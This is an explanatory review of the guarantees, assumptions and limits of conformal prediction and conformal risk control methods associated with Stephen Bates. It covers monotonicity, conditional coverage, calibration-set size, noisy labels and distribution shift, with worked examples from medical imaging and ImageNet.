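# Criticisms and limits of Stephen Bates's work on conformal prediction and risk control

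## What the methods guarantee and what they assume

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods for attaching a margin of error to the output of a predictive model, which can be anything from a linear regression to a large neural network. Instead of a single answer, the method returns a set of possible answers, called a prediction set, and guarantees that the set contains the true answer with a probability the user picks in advance, such as 90%. Statisticians call this probability coverage. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing the idea in the late 1990s.

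Stephen Bates helped bring conformal prediction into modern machine learning. He earned his doctorate in statistics at Stanford under Emmanuel Candès and then worked with Michael I. Jordan at Berkeley, according to the MIT Jameel Clinic's *Stephen Bates* profile, before joining MIT as an assistant professor in 2023. He wrote much of his work on the subject with Anastasios Angelopoulos. *Conformal Risk Control*, by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), opens with their most ambitious statement of purpose, which is to give a trained model performance guarantees to ensure its "safe deployment". How far users can rely on the guarantees depends on their exact wording and assumptions, both of which are narrower than that phrase suggests.

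### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, starts from a trained model. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain it with an image classifier that estimates a probability for every class. The user sets aside a calibration set of n labelled images not used in training (500 in their example). For each image, the user computes a score that measures how badly the model did, for instance one minus the probability it gave to the correct class. This score is near 0 when the model gave the correct class a high probability and near 1 when it gave that class almost none.

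The user then sorts the n scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold, where α is the error rate the user will tolerate. With 500 images and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 451st smallest score. The prediction set for a new image contains every class whose score is at or below the threshold. The set might contain one class for an easy image and a dozen for a hard one.

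The proof makes no assumptions about the model. It assumes that the new image and the 500 calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The score for the new image's true class is then equally likely to take any of the 501 places when ranked with the calibration scores. The prediction set contains the true class exactly when that score is among the lowest 451, which has probability 451/501, or just over 90%. In general, coverage is at least 1 − α and, if there are no ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

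"The same sort of thing" here means exchangeable. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in the forthcoming textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define a sequence of random quantities as exchangeable if reordering it leaves its joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool, even though they are not independent. Exchangeability is a weak assumption by statistical standards, but a new scanner or a new hospital can break it. In a November 2024 lecture, recorded in notes by Hu and Zhou (2024), *6.S951 Modern Mathematical Statistics*, Bates lists "any distribution" among the advantages of these methods, which is right provided the calibration cases and the future cases share the same distribution.

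The 90% is an average over new cases and over the calibration sets that the user might have drawn, so it is not guaranteed for any one patient or group of patients. Any model can have 90% coverage, but whether its prediction sets are small enough to be informative depends on the model and the choice of score. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are pure noise, the sets hold a random sample of the labels, just large enough to reach the required coverage.

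### From coverage to risk

Coverage counts each output as either a hit or a miss, which suits some tasks badly. If a model outlines a tumour in a scan pixel by pixel, an outline that leaves out one tumour pixel in ten thousand counts as a miss, just as an outline of the wrong organ does. Bates and his collaborators therefore replaced the miss with a loss, a number that measures how bad the error on one case is, and sought to limit the risk, which is the expected loss. For the tumour, the loss is the share of its pixels that the outline leaves out. A single parameter, λ, sets how cautious the output is. Raising λ lowers the probability a pixel needs to be included in the outline. This can only add pixels, so the share missed never rises. A loss that never rises as λ increases is called monotone, and this property is important to the method.

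They built three methods on this plan. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) introduced the first in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*. The user picks a risk limit α and a failure probability δ, and the method chooses a value of λ whose true risk is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. With δ = 0.1, if many hospitals each calibrated the model on their own random sample from the same population, on average at least nine in ten would have a risk within the limit, and the rest would have no way of knowing that theirs exceeded it.

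The method computes an upper confidence bound on the risk at each λ and chooses the smallest λ for which the bound is below α at that λ and every larger one. In the simplest version, for losses between 0 and 1, the average calibration loss must be below α − √(log(1/δ)/2n). With 1,000 cases, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the average loss must be below about 0.066. This is the crudest bound, which Bates and colleagues give for illustration; they recommend tighter ones. The proof requires monotonicity, meaning that the risk never rises as λ increases. To choose a less cautious setting than the λ at which the true risk is exactly α, the method would need an upper bound below α at that λ, which happens with probability at most δ. The proof only needs the bound to hold at this one point because the risk can't rise at larger λ.

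*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues), which appeared later in 2021 and was published in a journal in 2025, drops the requirement. It treats the choice of λ as a multiple hypothesis testing problem. The user chooses a finite grid of settings. For each setting, the null hypothesis is that its risk exceeds α, and the calibration data yield a p-value against it. A correction for multiple testing then keeps the probability of accepting any setting whose risk exceeds α below δ. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides δ by the number of settings, so with 100 settings and δ = 0.1, each must pass at the 0.001 level. A less conservative correction tests the settings in an order fixed beforehand, each at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure.

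The user may then pick any cleared setting, even by looking at the same data again, and as before, the risk is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. The loss need not be monotone, and λ can have several dimensions. If no setting is cleared, the method abstains. Both 2021 methods assume that the cases are independent draws from one distribution, which is a slightly stronger assumption than exchangeability.

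*Conformal Risk Control* gives up the "with probability 1 − δ" and bounds only the expected risk, averaged over calibration sets as well as over new cases. If B is the largest possible loss, the rule is to choose the smallest λ at which

(sum of the n calibration losses + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With n = 99, losses between 0 and 1, and α = 0.1, the calibration losses may sum to at most 9, since (9 + 1)/100 = 0.1. The extra 1 is the largest possible loss for the new case, used because its actual loss is unknown. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, the rule allows nine misses among the 99 calibration cases, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score, the same as in split conformal prediction.

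To prove the guarantee, suppose the new case's loss were also known, and let λ′ be the least cautious setting at which all 100 losses average at most 0.1. The actual rule assigns the new case the maximum loss, so the setting it chooses is at least as cautious as λ′. By monotonicity, the new case's loss is no larger at the chosen setting than at λ′. The value of λ′ depends on the 100 cases but not on their order. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the 100, so its expected loss at λ′ is their average loss, which is at most 0.1. The theorem also requires every loss to be at most α at the most cautious setting, along with a technical continuity condition. Under somewhat stronger conditions, the expected risk is also at least α − 2B/(n + 1), so the rule is only slightly more cautious than necessary.

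Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the rule on images of gut polyps pooled from five public datasets, using an existing segmentation model called PraNet. They set α = 0.1, calibrated on 1,000 images and tested on the other 781, and repeated this over 1,000 random splits. The average risk was 0.0987, within the theoretical range of 0.098 to 0.1 for 1,000 calibration images. In three other tasks (labelling objects in photographs, classifying images within a hierarchy and answering questions), the average risk was within 0.0005 of the target.

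However, the standard deviation over the polyp splits was 0.0114, much larger than the 0.0013 gap between the mean and the limit. If the results were roughly bell-shaped, about 45% of the splits ended above 0.1. Part of that spread is noise from testing on only 781 images, and none of it contradicts the theorem, which concerns the mean. Giving up δ lets the expected-risk rule accept an average calibration loss of about 0.099 here, where the simple bound from the first method would allow only 0.066. The outlines are tighter as a result, but the risk after any particular calibration may well exceed the limit.

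### When more caution can raise the loss

The same researchers point out the first serious limit, which is that many natural losses are not monotone. One is the false discovery rate, which in the polyp example is the share of marked pixels that are healthy tissue. Raising the threshold for marking a pixel usually lowers this rate, but not always, because the first pixels to drop out may be correctly marked. Another arises in selective classification, where a model answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and the user wants to limit the error rate among those answers.

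The rule in *Conformal Risk Control* has no guarantee for such losses, as Angelopoulos and colleagues prove by counterexample. In a small version, there are 19 calibration cases and α = 0.1, so the rule tolerates a total loss of 1. The loss is always 0 at the most cautious setting. At every other setting it is a fair coin flip between 0 and 1, independent for every case and every setting, so the true risk there is 0.5. The chance that 19 flips at one setting produce at most a single 1 is about one in 26,000. With 100 settings, the rule nearly always ends at the most cautious one. With 100,000, about 98% of the time it selects another setting that met the limit by chance, and the overall risk is about 0.49. If the coin is biased towards 1 and enough settings are added, the risk can be made arbitrarily close to its maximum. The proof above fails at the step that assumes a more cautious setting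 means a smaller loss.

Real loss functions don't look like the one in this example, because neighbouring values of a tuning parameter give similar outputs and their losses therefore rise and fall together. The example rules out a general theorem but doesn't show how often the rule fails in practice.

The same paper's fix is to "monotonize" the loss, replacing the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. The new loss is monotone by construction and never smaller than the original, so the guarantee holds again. This makes the method overly cautious, because a high loss at one setting carries over to every less cautious setting. According to the paper, the method has power only when the original loss is nearly monotone. A less conservative variant monotonizes the average loss instead of each case's loss, but its proof holds only in the limit of unlimited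 calibration data.

In 2021, a year before the counterexample, *Learn then Test* provided a valid method for non-monotone losses, with a high-probability guarantee but no bound on the expected risk. Two papers from 2026 address that gap, and Bates is not an author of either.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, observes that the proof of the 2022 theorem has two steps. Monotonicity makes the choice of λ stable, and stability controls the risk. Only the second step is essential. Angelopoulos measures stability by leaving out each of the n + 1 cases in turn, choosing λ from the rest, and averaging the losses on the omitted cases. A reference procedure instead chooses λ from all n + 1 cases at once. The original procedure is β-stable if its average loss exceeds the reference procedure's by at most β in expectation. If it is β-stable and the reference procedure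 keeps the risk at or below α − β, the original procedure keeps the risk at or below α. For a monotone loss β is zero, which gives the 2022 theorem.

For other losses the user has to know β. Angelopoulos derives bounds for several cases. If the loss changes smoothly with λ and the average loss crosses α steeply and only once, β shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In selective classification, β depends on how many places the threshold can jump when one case is removed. This number is small if the model's confidence ranks its errors sensibly. For an arbitrary bounded loss on a finite grid, the excess shrinks only like 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. In his experiments, though, he estimates β by the bootstrap, resampling the calibration data many times, instead of using these bounds. He does not prove that the estimate is good enough and leaves that to future work, so the corrected method as he runs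 it does not yet have the finite-sample guarantee it was meant to provide.

The estimates of β are reassuringly small. For selective classification on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, β was estimated at 0.006 with 1,000 calibration cases and a target accuracy of 90%. Accuracy was just under 90% with the uncorrected rule, just over with the corrected rule, and well over with *Learn then Test*, which declined to answer more often than it needed to. For the false discovery rate on the polyp images, β was about 0.00007, too small to matter.

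Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, do not assume stability. They revisit the counterexample and observe that the excess risk depends on how many settings the rule can search relative to the number of calibration cases, as the coin-flip numbers above also suggest. For a grid of m settings and n calibration cases, they prove that the expected risk exceeds α by at most a term of order √(log m / n), and that no better rate is possible for this rule in general. Lowering the target from α by that term restores the exact guarantee. They assume independent cases, a bounded loss, and a most cautious setting whose true risk is below the reduced target.

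The term is not small at ordinary sample sizes. With 100 settings and 1,000 cases it is 0.056, so a user who wants a risk of 0.1 must aim at 0.044. With 10,000 cases it falls to 0.018. The condition on the most cautious setting can also be restrictive. Aldirawi and colleagues tested the corrected rule on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, with a target of 0.33 and a loss that combined missed objects with a penalty for oversized sets. The corrected rule exceeded the target in about 1% of random splits, against 48% for the ordinary rule, and its sets averaged 8.7 objects, against 12.6 with monotonizing. But the reduced target under their formula is about 0.29, and they estimate the risk of the most cautious setting at about 0.32. They acknowledge that they have not established the condition there, and on these figures it appears to fail. The 48% also counts less against the ordinary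 rule than it seems to, because that rule aims to control only the mean risk, which was close to the target.

For a badly behaved loss, the finite-grid correction offers less advantage over *Learn then Test* than one might hope. With 100 settings and 1,000 labelled cases, the correction needs a margin of 0.056. On the same problem with δ = 0.1, *Learn then Test* needs about 0.059 using Bonferroni's correction and the simplest p-value, or about 0.034 if the settings are tested in a well-chosen fixed order. The finite-grid correction bounds the average loss, while *Learn then Test* gives a bound that holds in nine calibrations out of ten, and neither guarantee implies the other.

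## Average guarantees, individual cases and the need for labelled data

Split conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, which is an average over both cases and calibration sets. A hospital may not care about either average, because its doctors want to know about the patient they are treating, and it will probably calibrate the model only once, on whatever labelled scans it has.

### Averaging over cases

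Prediction sets can meet a 90% coverage guarantee while containing the right diagnosis for 95% of patients in a group that makes up nine-tenths of the population and for 45% of everyone else, because 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023), which Bates co-wrote, describes a hypothetical head-scan model whose sets list only common and fairly harmless conditions and never a brain haemorrhage. That model can also reach 90% coverage if haemorrhages are rare enough.

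Real models show the same unevenness. When Ding and colleagues ran split conformal prediction on 50,000 ImageNet photographs with a 90% target, overall coverage was 89.8%. Coverage was 99.2% for photographs of flamingos and 50.8% for photographs of water jugs.

Conditional coverage would remedy this by guaranteeing 90% coverage for each individual input. No useful method can guarantee that for every distribution the data might have, as a distribution-free method must. Vovk proved a version of this result in 2012, as did Lei and Wasserman in 2014, and the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues, including Bates, gives a short proof.

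Some inputs, such as scans, are so detailed that no two are ever identical. For any such input x and any answer y, however absurd, we can imagine a world that matches the real one except that the exact pair (x, y) occurs one time in a billion. In that world x only ever occurs with y, so a method with the guarantee must include y in its set for x at least 90% of the time. But 1,000 data points have at most a one-in-a-million chance of containing the added pair. The data therefore almost never distinguish the two worlds, and the method must include y nearly as often in the real one. Making the added pair even rarer removes the remaining difference between the two rates.

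The set for x therefore contains y with probability at least 90%, for every x and every y. A user could do as well by ignoring the data and returning every possible answer 90% of the time and no answer otherwise. If the answer is a number, the interval is infinitely long at least 90% of the time.

This proof uses only the requirement that the guarantee hold for all distributions, so it applies to any method with that guarantee, not just conformal prediction. Such a method gives useless sets even on well-behaved data. The only ways to avoid this are to assume something about the distribution or to accept a weaker guarantee.

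A weaker requirement is 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude method achieves this by aiming for 99% coverage overall. At most 1% of all cases are then misses, and even if they all fell in one group of the minimum size, that group's coverage would still be 90%. The textbook also proves that no distribution-free method can do appreciably better. Any method that meets the requirement must produce sets at least as long on average as those the crude method (or a variant that sometimes returns an empty set) would give if the true distribution were known. With bell-shaped errors of constant spread, that makes the intervals about 57% longer than ordinary 90% intervals. The requirement is too strong because "every group" includes groups made up only of inputs whose answers turn out to be unusual, and when inputs never repeat, no finite sample can rule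 such groups out.

Practitioners can still define a limited number of groups in advance and calibrate separately in each. The textbook proves that coverage is then at least 90% in every group. Most practical work on conditional coverage either does this or tries to improve the model so that a single threshold works for everyone.

### Making the margin follow the input

In regression, the simplest score is the residual, the distance between the prediction and the true value. With this score, split conformal prediction pools the residuals of all calibration cases and puts the same margin around every prediction. If errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 in half the cases and 3 in the other half, the shared 90% margin is about 3.8. It covers nearly all of the low-variance cases and 80% of the high-variance ones.

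In *Marginally Useful*, Cotton (2026) quantifies the loss from this pooling for a version of conformal prediction that outputs a whole distribution. Cotton judges forecasts by their log score, the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Even with unlimited calibration data, the average log score falls short of the best possible by the mutual information between the residual and the input, which measures how much the input reveals about the error. No recalibration that ignores the input can reduce this shortfall. The shortfall also equals the rate at which a gambler who knew the true distribution could grow their wealth by betting at odds set from the pooled forecast.

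The identity is correct but narrower than the paper's title suggests. It concerns density forecasts, not the prediction sets that the guarantee covers, and Cotton exempts methods whose margin varies with the input, including the simple method of dividing each residual by an estimate of its spread. Cotton also calls conformal prediction "often ideal" when the user's goal is coverage, as in drawing up a shortlist. The criticism applies to anyone who offers 90% coverage as evidence of a good forecast. The textbook similarly recommends using conformal prediction alongside a model, not in place of one.

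Five years earlier, Feldman, Bates and Romano (2021), in *Improving Conditional Coverage via Orthogonal Quantile Regression*, had tried to make the margin adapt more closely to the input. Quantile regression trains a model to predict two percentiles of the answer for each input, say the 5th and the 95th, which together form a 90% interval. If the intervals have 90% coverage at every input, an interval's length is unrelated to whether it misses the answer. Feldman and colleagues therefore add a penalty during training for any correlation between length and coverage.

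They tested this on simulated data in which a fifth of the cases belonged to a minority with more variable answers. Ordinary quantile regression covered 80% of the majority and 66% of the minority. With the penalty, coverage rose to 87% and 83%, while the minority's intervals widened by 42% and the majority's by 2%.

Results on nine real datasets were more mixed. After a conformal step had brought overall coverage to 90%, Feldman and colleagues compared it with coverage in the worst-covered region they could find. The penalty narrowed the gap on six datasets and widened it on three, and it lengthened the intervals on all nine. On naval propulsion data, the intervals became nearly three times as long and the gap grew by 77%. The condition they enforce is necessary but not sufficient for conditional coverage, because a band of constant width satisfies it however unevenly it covers. They acknowledge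 that the method does not guarantee conditional coverage with a finite sample, and suggest combining it with separate calibration for groups chosen beforehand.

More calibration data won't fix the problem either. In *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications*, Min, Peng and Zou (2026) bound the error in conditional coverage by three terms, which come from estimating the score, calibrating on a finite sample, and the mismatch between the threshold used and the one each input needs. For a score fixed before calibration, more calibration cases shrink only the calibration term. Under assumptions about the distribution, the methods they study can make the other terms vanish as the data grow, but this is weaker than a guarantee at the sample size the user has.

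### Calibrating for classes and groups

Calibrating each group separately gives an exact guarantee, provided each group has enough labelled cases. With a 90% target, a class with fewer than nine calibration examples has no finite threshold, so the method must put that class in every prediction set. With a thousand classes, the sets can become too large to be useful if many classes are this rare.

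Ding and colleagues pool data from classes with similar score distributions. They use part of the calibration data to summarise each class by several percentiles of its scores, then group classes with similar summaries using a standard clustering algorithm. They use the rest to set one threshold per cluster. Classes too rare to cluster get the ordinary threshold for the whole dataset.

The table gives their ImageNet results for the simplest score, which is one minus the model's probability for the class. The first number is the average distance of a class's coverage from 90%, in percentage points, and the second is the average number of labels in a set.

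| Calibration images per class (average) | One threshold for all | One per class | One per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2; 1.9 | 7.7; 354.4 | 4.9; 2.5 |
| 20 | 5.2; 1.9 | 5.4; 23.0 | 3.9; 2.7 |
| 75 | 5.2; 1.9 | 2.8; 4.2 | 2.8; 2.7 |

At 20 images per class, clustering removes about a quarter of the unevenness in coverage across classes and adds less than one label to the average set. That is a worthwhile trade, though with 1,000 classes it still requires 20,000 labelled images. The improvement also depends on the score. With a score designed to adapt to the difficulty of the input, a single threshold for all classes already kept each class's coverage within 2.6 points of the target on average, and clustering did no better at 20 images per class. However, the sets produced with that score contained about 26 labels on average.

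Clustering gives up the guarantee for each class. Coverage is at least 90% for each cluster as a whole, but it can be lower for a single class. The shortfall can be as large as the difference between the score distributions within the cluster, which the user doesn't know. Rare classes, which may be the ones that matter most in medicine, have only the guarantee on average coverage across all classes.

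Aldirawi and Guo (2026), in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, keep the exact guarantee and extend it from coverage to other monotone losses. They apply the rule from *Conformal Risk Control* separately within groups fixed in advance, which keeps the expected loss in each group at or below its limit. For overlapping groups, they calibrate each group and output the union of the resulting sets. This preserves the guarantee but can make the sets larger than necessary.

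Aldirawi and Guo's medical example uses 2,428 retinal photographs graded from 0 to 4 for diabetic eye disease. The loss is the distance from the true grade to the nearest grade in the prediction set, and the risk, or average loss, is meant to stay below 0.1. With a single threshold for everyone, the risk among severe cases was 0.208. Calibrating three groups separately reduced it to 0.036. Aldirawi and Guo could not verify how the classifier's training images were kept separate from these photographs, so they present the figures as descriptive.

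Calibrating each grade separately did not work. Because the loss can be as large as 4, a group needs at least 4/0.1 − 1 = 39 cases before the rule can choose anything but its most cautious setting. Grade 3 had about 23 on average, and the rule chose that setting in all 100 random splits. Aldirawi and Guo prove that, below this minimum, any deterministic rule that has the same guarantee and uses only the group's own data must choose the most cautious setting, even when every calibration loss is zero. Using data from other groups can avoid this limit, but the exact guarantee then needs further justification.

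### Averaging over calibration sets

All of these group guarantees still average over calibration sets. Conformal prediction has a reputation for working with calibration sets of any size, which is attractive where labels are scarce. But Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, argue that this average has little relevance to a clinic. A clinic calibrates once, or rarely, and then applies the same threshold to many patients. The coverage for those patients is the calibration-conditional coverage, meaning the coverage obtained with that particular calibration set.

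Kladny and colleagues trained a classifier on 10,000 images of nine types of colon tissue. They then calibrated it repeatedly on small, separate batches of other images, with a 90% target, and measured the resulting coverage each time. Average coverage exceeded 90%, as the theorem requires, but with 10 images per batch, 19% of calibrations gave coverage below 85%.

This almost exactly matches the theory. With 10 cases and a 90% target, the threshold is the largest of the 10 calibration scores. Coverage falls below 85% only if all 10 scores lie in the lowest 85% of the score distribution, which has probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 19.7%. The probability is about 11% for 50 cases and under 2% for 200, and in the experiment the shortfall had disappeared at 200. With 1,000 cases, coverage lies between about 88% and 92% in 95% of calibrations. These figures assume independent cases, because exchangeability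 alone does not ensure that coverage varies less as the calibration set grows.

The experiment illustrates a known fact. The textbook credits the underlying result to Vovk in 2012, and in 2023 Ding and colleagues similarly calculated a 10.7% chance that a class with 10 calibration examples ends up with coverage below 80%. With a thousand such classes, about a hundred would typically fall below 80%, even though the guarantee holds for every class. Kladny and colleagues' paper is valuable as a warning about how people use the theorem. The guarantee is valid for any sample size, but that is a poor reason to calibrate a medical device on 10 images.

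They also concede that their argument does not generally apply to risk-controlling prediction sets or *Learn then Test*, which Bates and his collaborators published four years earlier. Both methods limit the probability of drawing a bad calibration set. The concession rightly leaves out conformal risk control, which bounds only the average and is open to the same criticism.

### What the stronger guarantee costs in labels

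For a loss between 0 and 1 and a risk limit of α, conformal risk control needs at least 1/α − 1 labelled cases before it can return anything but its most cautious output. That is 9 cases for a limit of 0.1 and 99 for a limit of 0.01. These numbers are enough only if the model makes no errors on the calibration set.

A guarantee that holds for nine calibration sets out of ten needs more labelled data than one that holds only on average. Hoeffding's inequality, the simple bound given earlier, needs a margin of about 0.034 at n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, and halving that margin takes four times as many labels. Even if the model never errs, the bound requires at least 116 labelled cases to meet a limit of 0.1 and more than 11,500 to meet a limit of 0.01.

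The tighter bounds in the papers make a large difference. When the loss is either a hit or a miss, an exact binomial calculation shows that 22 cases without an error are enough to meet a limit of 0.1, and 230 are enough for 0.01. For coverage, the textbook shows how to adjust the threshold using the exact distribution of calibration-conditional coverage. With 1,000 cases, a 90% target and δ = 0.1, the user takes roughly the 913th smallest score instead of the 901st, which raises average coverage by only 1.2 percentage points. A hospital with 1,000 labelled scans therefore has little reason to settle for the weaker guarantee, but one with 20 scans can get the stronger guarantee at this level only by returning the most cautious output.

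A user who wants both kinds of protection needs many times more labels, because each group needs its own sample. Fifty groups with 1,000 cases each require 50,000 labels, and a rare disease may not have 1,000 recorded cases anywhere.

### Imperfect and automatic labels

One way to get more labels is to accept less accurate ones. Calibration on noisy labels guarantees coverage of the recorded label, which can differ from coverage of the true label by at most the share of labels that are wrong. Whether true coverage is higher or lower depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong at random, and the wrong labels are so implausible under the model that they never enter the prediction sets. To cover 90% of the recorded labels, the sets must cover 90/95, or 94.7%, of the true ones. Bates and several collaborators showed in 2022 that noise which tends to raise the calibration scores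 makes the sets larger than necessary, but coverage of the true labels still meets the target.

The opposite can happen if annotators see the model's prediction and sometimes accept it when it is wrong. Those labels get low scores, so the cases are counted as covered. If they make up 5% of cases and the true answer lies outside the set each time, a measured coverage of 90% means a real coverage of 85%. Showing annotators a model's suggestion is a common way to save money on labelling, so the reassuring result may not hold for cheaply labelled data.

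Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and others introduced in 2023, uses automatic labels without assuming they are accurate. To estimate an average, such as an error rate, the user first computes it on a large unlabelled sample, with a model's predictions in place of labels. The user then measures the bias from those predictions on a small sample with human labels and subtracts it. The estimate is right on average however bad the predictions are, provided both samples come from the same distribution.

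The number of human labels this saves depends on how accurate the automatic labels are. Suppose the model's true error rate is 10%, and the user has 1,000 human labels and 100,000 unlabelled cases. If in 2% of cases the automatic labels are wrong about whether the model erred, equally often in each direction, the combined estimate is about as precise as one from 4,300 human labels. If they are wrong in 10% of cases, the basic version of the method is slightly less precise than using the 1,000 human labels alone.

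In 2024 Einbinder, Ringel and Romano extended the approach to risk-controlling prediction sets, using unlabelled data to tighten the upper bound on the risk. The correction term ranges from −1 to 1, twice the range of the original loss, so with 1,000 labels Hoeffding's inequality gives it a margin of about 0.068 instead of 0.034. Good automatic labels therefore reduce the number of labelled examples needed only if the bound takes account of the correction's small variance.

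## When the data in use differ from the calibration data

Labelled cases help only if they resemble the cases the model will be used on. A hospital may calibrate on last year's scans and then start to see older patients. A model that proposes new proteins influences which proteins the laboratory measures next. A fraudster may keep altering an input until the model gets it wrong. In each situation, the calibration cases and the new case are no longer exchangeable, so the proofs behind the guarantees no longer apply. Bates and his collaborators had published methods for all three situations by 2022, before most of the criticism discussed below. Each method replaces exchangeability with another assumption, which may be no easier to check.

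### Shifts the user can describe

Suppose a fifth of the calibration patients are over 70, but half of future patients will be. Older patients are then 2.5 times as common in use as in the calibration set, and younger ones 0.625 times as common. This number is the density ratio, w(x). If only the mix of inputs changes, and not the relation of answer to input, the change is a covariate shift. For this case, Angelopoulos and colleagues give a weighted rule in *Conformal Risk Control*. For a new input x, it chooses the smallest λ at which

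(sum of w(Xᵢ) × lossᵢ + w(x) × B) / (sum of w(Xᵢ) + w(x)) ≤ α.

With equal weights, this is the ordinary rule. Suppose that at some λ the model misses an average of 5% of the tumour in younger patients and 25% in older ones. The plain average over 1,000 calibration cases is 9%, so the ordinary rule accepts that λ for a limit of 10%. But the risk among future patients is 15%. The weighted average is also 15%, so the weighted rule moves to a more cautious setting.

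The guarantee holds at any sample size, but uneven weights make the data less informative. By the usual rule of thumb, the 1,000 cases in this example are about as informative as 640 equally weighted ones. The method also does little for a very unusual patient. If the calibration weights sum to 1,000 and the loss is at most 1, an input more than 111 times as common in use as in calibration gets the most cautious output, even if every calibration loss was zero. The theorem does not cover an input that could never have occurred in the calibration data, because its ratio is not finite.

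The larger difficulty is that the user has to know w. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest estimating it by training a classifier to distinguish unlabelled new inputs from the calibration inputs. If the classifier gives an input probability p of being new, p/(1 − p) is proportional to w. They leave "the full investigation" of estimated ratios to future research, so their theorem does not cover the version that most users would run.

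The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues cites later work on approximate weights and, in an exercise, describes a more cautious approach. The user lists the plausible ratios, computes the threshold for each, and uses the largest threshold. Coverage is then at least 90% if the true ratio is on the list. If the list contained every possible ratio, the method would guarantee coverage for each individual input, and no distribution-free method can do that and still be useful. The user therefore has to rule out some shifts in advance.

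### Shifts nobody can describe

For arbitrary shifts, *Conformal Risk Control* offers a bound on the damage instead of a correction. It uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Writing Zᵢ for the i-th calibration case and Zₙ₊₁ for the new one, the bound as printed is

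expected risk ≤ α + B × [TV(Z₁, Zₙ₊₁) + … + TV(Zₙ, Zₙ₊₁)].

The bracket is a sum over calibration cases, not an average. With 1,000 cases, each at distance 0.05 from the new one, the bound adds 50B to the risk limit. Since no loss can exceed B, the bound is uninformative in this case.

The printed statement also omits the independence condition it needs. Suppose nine calibration scores all equal one random number between 0 and 1, and the new score is always 0.01 higher, wrapping around to 0 at 1. Every score has the same distribution, so all the distances are 0. Yet a threshold set at the largest calibration score misses the new score 99% of the time.

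For independent data with one common shift, a much better bound holds. The calibration data fix λ before the new case arrives. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023) prove in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* that, for any fixed λ and a loss between 0 and B, the expected loss differs between two distributions by at most B times the total variation distance (TV) between them. The risk is therefore at most α + B × TV, however many calibration cases there are. With B = 1, a distance of 0.05 can raise a 10% risk to 15%.

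Farinhas and colleagues' main theorem also covers dependent data, and it replaces the sum with a weighted average. A user who expects gradual drift can give recent cases more weight. In one experiment, they multiply the weight by 0.99 for each step into the past. The weights then never sum to more than 99, however long the record, so the rule's allowance for the unseen case is at least 0.01. That is a small part of a risk limit of 0.1, but it takes up all of a limit of 0.01.

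All these bounds depend on a distance that the user rarely knows and that can be misleadingly large for detailed inputs. If software can always identify which of two scanners made an image, the distance is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing, even if the model works equally well on both. The textbook notes that only the distributions of the scores matter, and these may be much closer together. But computing the scores of the true answers on new data requires labels.

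### What happens to individual classes

Average coverage can hold up when the data change, even if some classes lose coverage entirely. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, tested three families of vision-language models (CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP), which classify an image by matching it to written class names. They calibrated on ImageNet photographs with a 90% coverage target and tested on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same 1,000 classes.

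Average coverage fell only to about 86% for all three, but 10–12% of classes had coverage below 70%, and the worst class had 0% coverage. If every class had true coverage of 90%, chance would put almost no class below 70% with 50 drawings per class. The shift did not cause all of this undercoverage, because the worst class already had only about 20% coverage on ordinary photographs. The average shortfall per class grew two- to tenfold under the shifts they tested.

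Coverage was lower where the models were less accurate. The prediction set contained the true class 97–99% of the time when the model's top answer was right, and 65–75% of the time when it was wrong. Across classes, coverage on drawings had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with accuracy on drawings. Its correlation with accuracy, confidence and coverage on the calibration photographs was at most 0.19, so a user looking only at the calibration data could not have told which classes would have low coverage.

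Sharma and Dutta then tried several repairs. The table gives their results for CLIP on the drawings.

| Method | Data used from the drawings | Average coverage | Worst class | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | None | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 |
| One threshold per class | None | 87.3% | 0% | 45.3 |
| One threshold per cluster | None | 83.0% | 0% | 29.6 |
| Conf-OT, which realigns the scores | Unlabelled images | 89.8% | 0% | 27.9 |
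| One threshold per class, set on drawings | Labelled images | 91.1% | 75% | 39.2 |

The clustering method of Ding, Bates and others lowered average coverage here and did not improve it for the worst class. Raising the target from 90% to 99.9% brought the worst class to only 31%, while the average set grew to 453 of the 1,000 labels. Larger models were more accurate, but 10–13% of classes still had coverage below 70%. Labels from the drawings helped, but it took 15 per class, or 15,000 in all, to bring the worst class to about 53%.

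Sharma and Dutta used benchmark images and measured coverage, not harm. Still, their experiment is a fair test of the common practice of calibrating once on convenient data and quoting the average.

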